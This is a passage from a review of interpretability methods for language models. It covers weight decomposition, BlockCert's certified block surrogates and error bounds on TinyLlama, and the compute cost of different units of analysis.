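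The adversary can't try every combination of partial removals, so it searches for damaging ones and may miss some combinations of "unimportant" pieces that the model needs.

Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest language model to which researchers had applied such methods by late 2026. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares a hybrid of a transcoder and a weight decomposition with versions of VPD on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, and the hybrid gets better localization scores on all three. Qwen3-8B is over a hundred times larger than the model Bushnaq and colleagues used, but their work still shows in more detail that the pieces can explain how a language model makes particular predictions.

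### Keeping the block and certifying a copy

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) keeps the block as the unit of analysis and aims for a stronger guarantee. The method replaces each block $B_l$ with an explicit surrogate $\hat B_l$, a short program that applies listed matrices in a fixed order, and issues a certificate of how closely the two agree.

In all of Andric's experiments, the surrogate has the block's architecture and a direct copy of its weights, so any error comes from numerical differences between two pieces of software. The surrogate therefore contains every head and neuron of the original without explaining what any of them does. Andric acknowledges that working out what the weights mean remains a separate task.

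The certificate records the largest error on a set of prompts,

$$\varepsilon_l = \max_{\text{prompts, positions}} \lVert \hat h_{l+1} - h_{l+1}\rVert,$$

along with the share of tokens on which the error is at most 0.01, a similar measure of the effect on the model's loss, and digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation. A block passes if at least 94% of tokens are within the limit and at least 90% of the loss is essentially unaffected.

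TinyLlama, which has 22 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters, was tested on a standard set of four short prompts (90 tokens) and a harder set of ten prompts (251 tokens). In block 15, the weakest, about 94.5% of tokens were within the limit. Replacing every block changed the perplexity on the harder prompts by 0.00006. These measurements cover only a few hundred tokens, and the certificate does not apply to any other text.

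Andric also proves a theorem about errors in the whole model, and checked the proof by computer. If block $i$ can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L_i$, and its surrogate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_i$, then the total error $e$ obeys

$$e_{i+1} \le L_i\,e_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Applying this from the first block to the last gives

$$\lVert \hat F(x) - F(x)\rVert \le \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1} L_j.$$

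The theorem requires each $\varepsilon_i$ to hold for every possible input, but the certificates establish this only for the tested prompts. The bound is also far too loose to be useful. Andric's estimates of $L_i$ for five TinyLlama blocks lie between 160,000 and 600,000. Even with a factor of only 100,000 per block, an error of 0.002 in the first block would allow a final error of about $10^{102}$, while the largest error Andric observed was 2.13.

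In a further experiment, Andric multiplied the output of the MLP in TinyLlama's block 15 by 0.33. The model then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones, as measured by a keyword test. Similar changes to three blocks of Llama 3.2 3B had no effect. A researcher can record and repeat such an edit exactly without knowing why it works.

### The cost of a finer unit

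| Unit | What it starts from | What it has to match | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | A block state | The same state | The computation before and after it |
| Transcoder feature | An MLP's input | The MLP's output | Attention, and the MLP's own neurons |
| Singular direction | One matrix of a head or MLP | The matrix, then the model's predictions on a task | Joint work by several components |
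| Neuron | An MLP's input | Nothing, since it is part of the model | Attention, and functions spread over many neurons |
| Piece of the weights | The weight matrices | The weights, and the model's output after ablations | Mechanisms that need several pieces, until someone groups them |
| Certified surrogate | A block's weights | The block's output on chosen prompts | Any simpler account of the block |

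Finer units take more work, though the kind of work varies. Heap and colleagues' autoencoders have 64 features for every entry of the stream. For Pythia 6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 entries, that makes 262,144 features and about 2.1 billion parameters for a single depth, almost a third as many as the whole model. A FLUX.1 attribution graph explains one feature in one image and takes up to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU. Singular directions take little compute, but the weights that select them must be retrained for each task. Neurons need no training, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them to name. VPD has to run its adversary throughout training. By comparison, extracting five TinyLlama blocks with BlockCert took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

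A whole block is still the sensible unit for studying whether replacing that block would affect the rest of the model. An engineer who moves a model to new software, or compresses or deletes a block, needs to know how much the block's output has changed and how this affects the predictions. Knowing which neurons produced the output would not help much. Whole blocks also suit a first search for where something happens, as Mueller and colleagues suggested, because testing 36 blocks takes seconds and the researcher then knows where to spend the 40 minutes.
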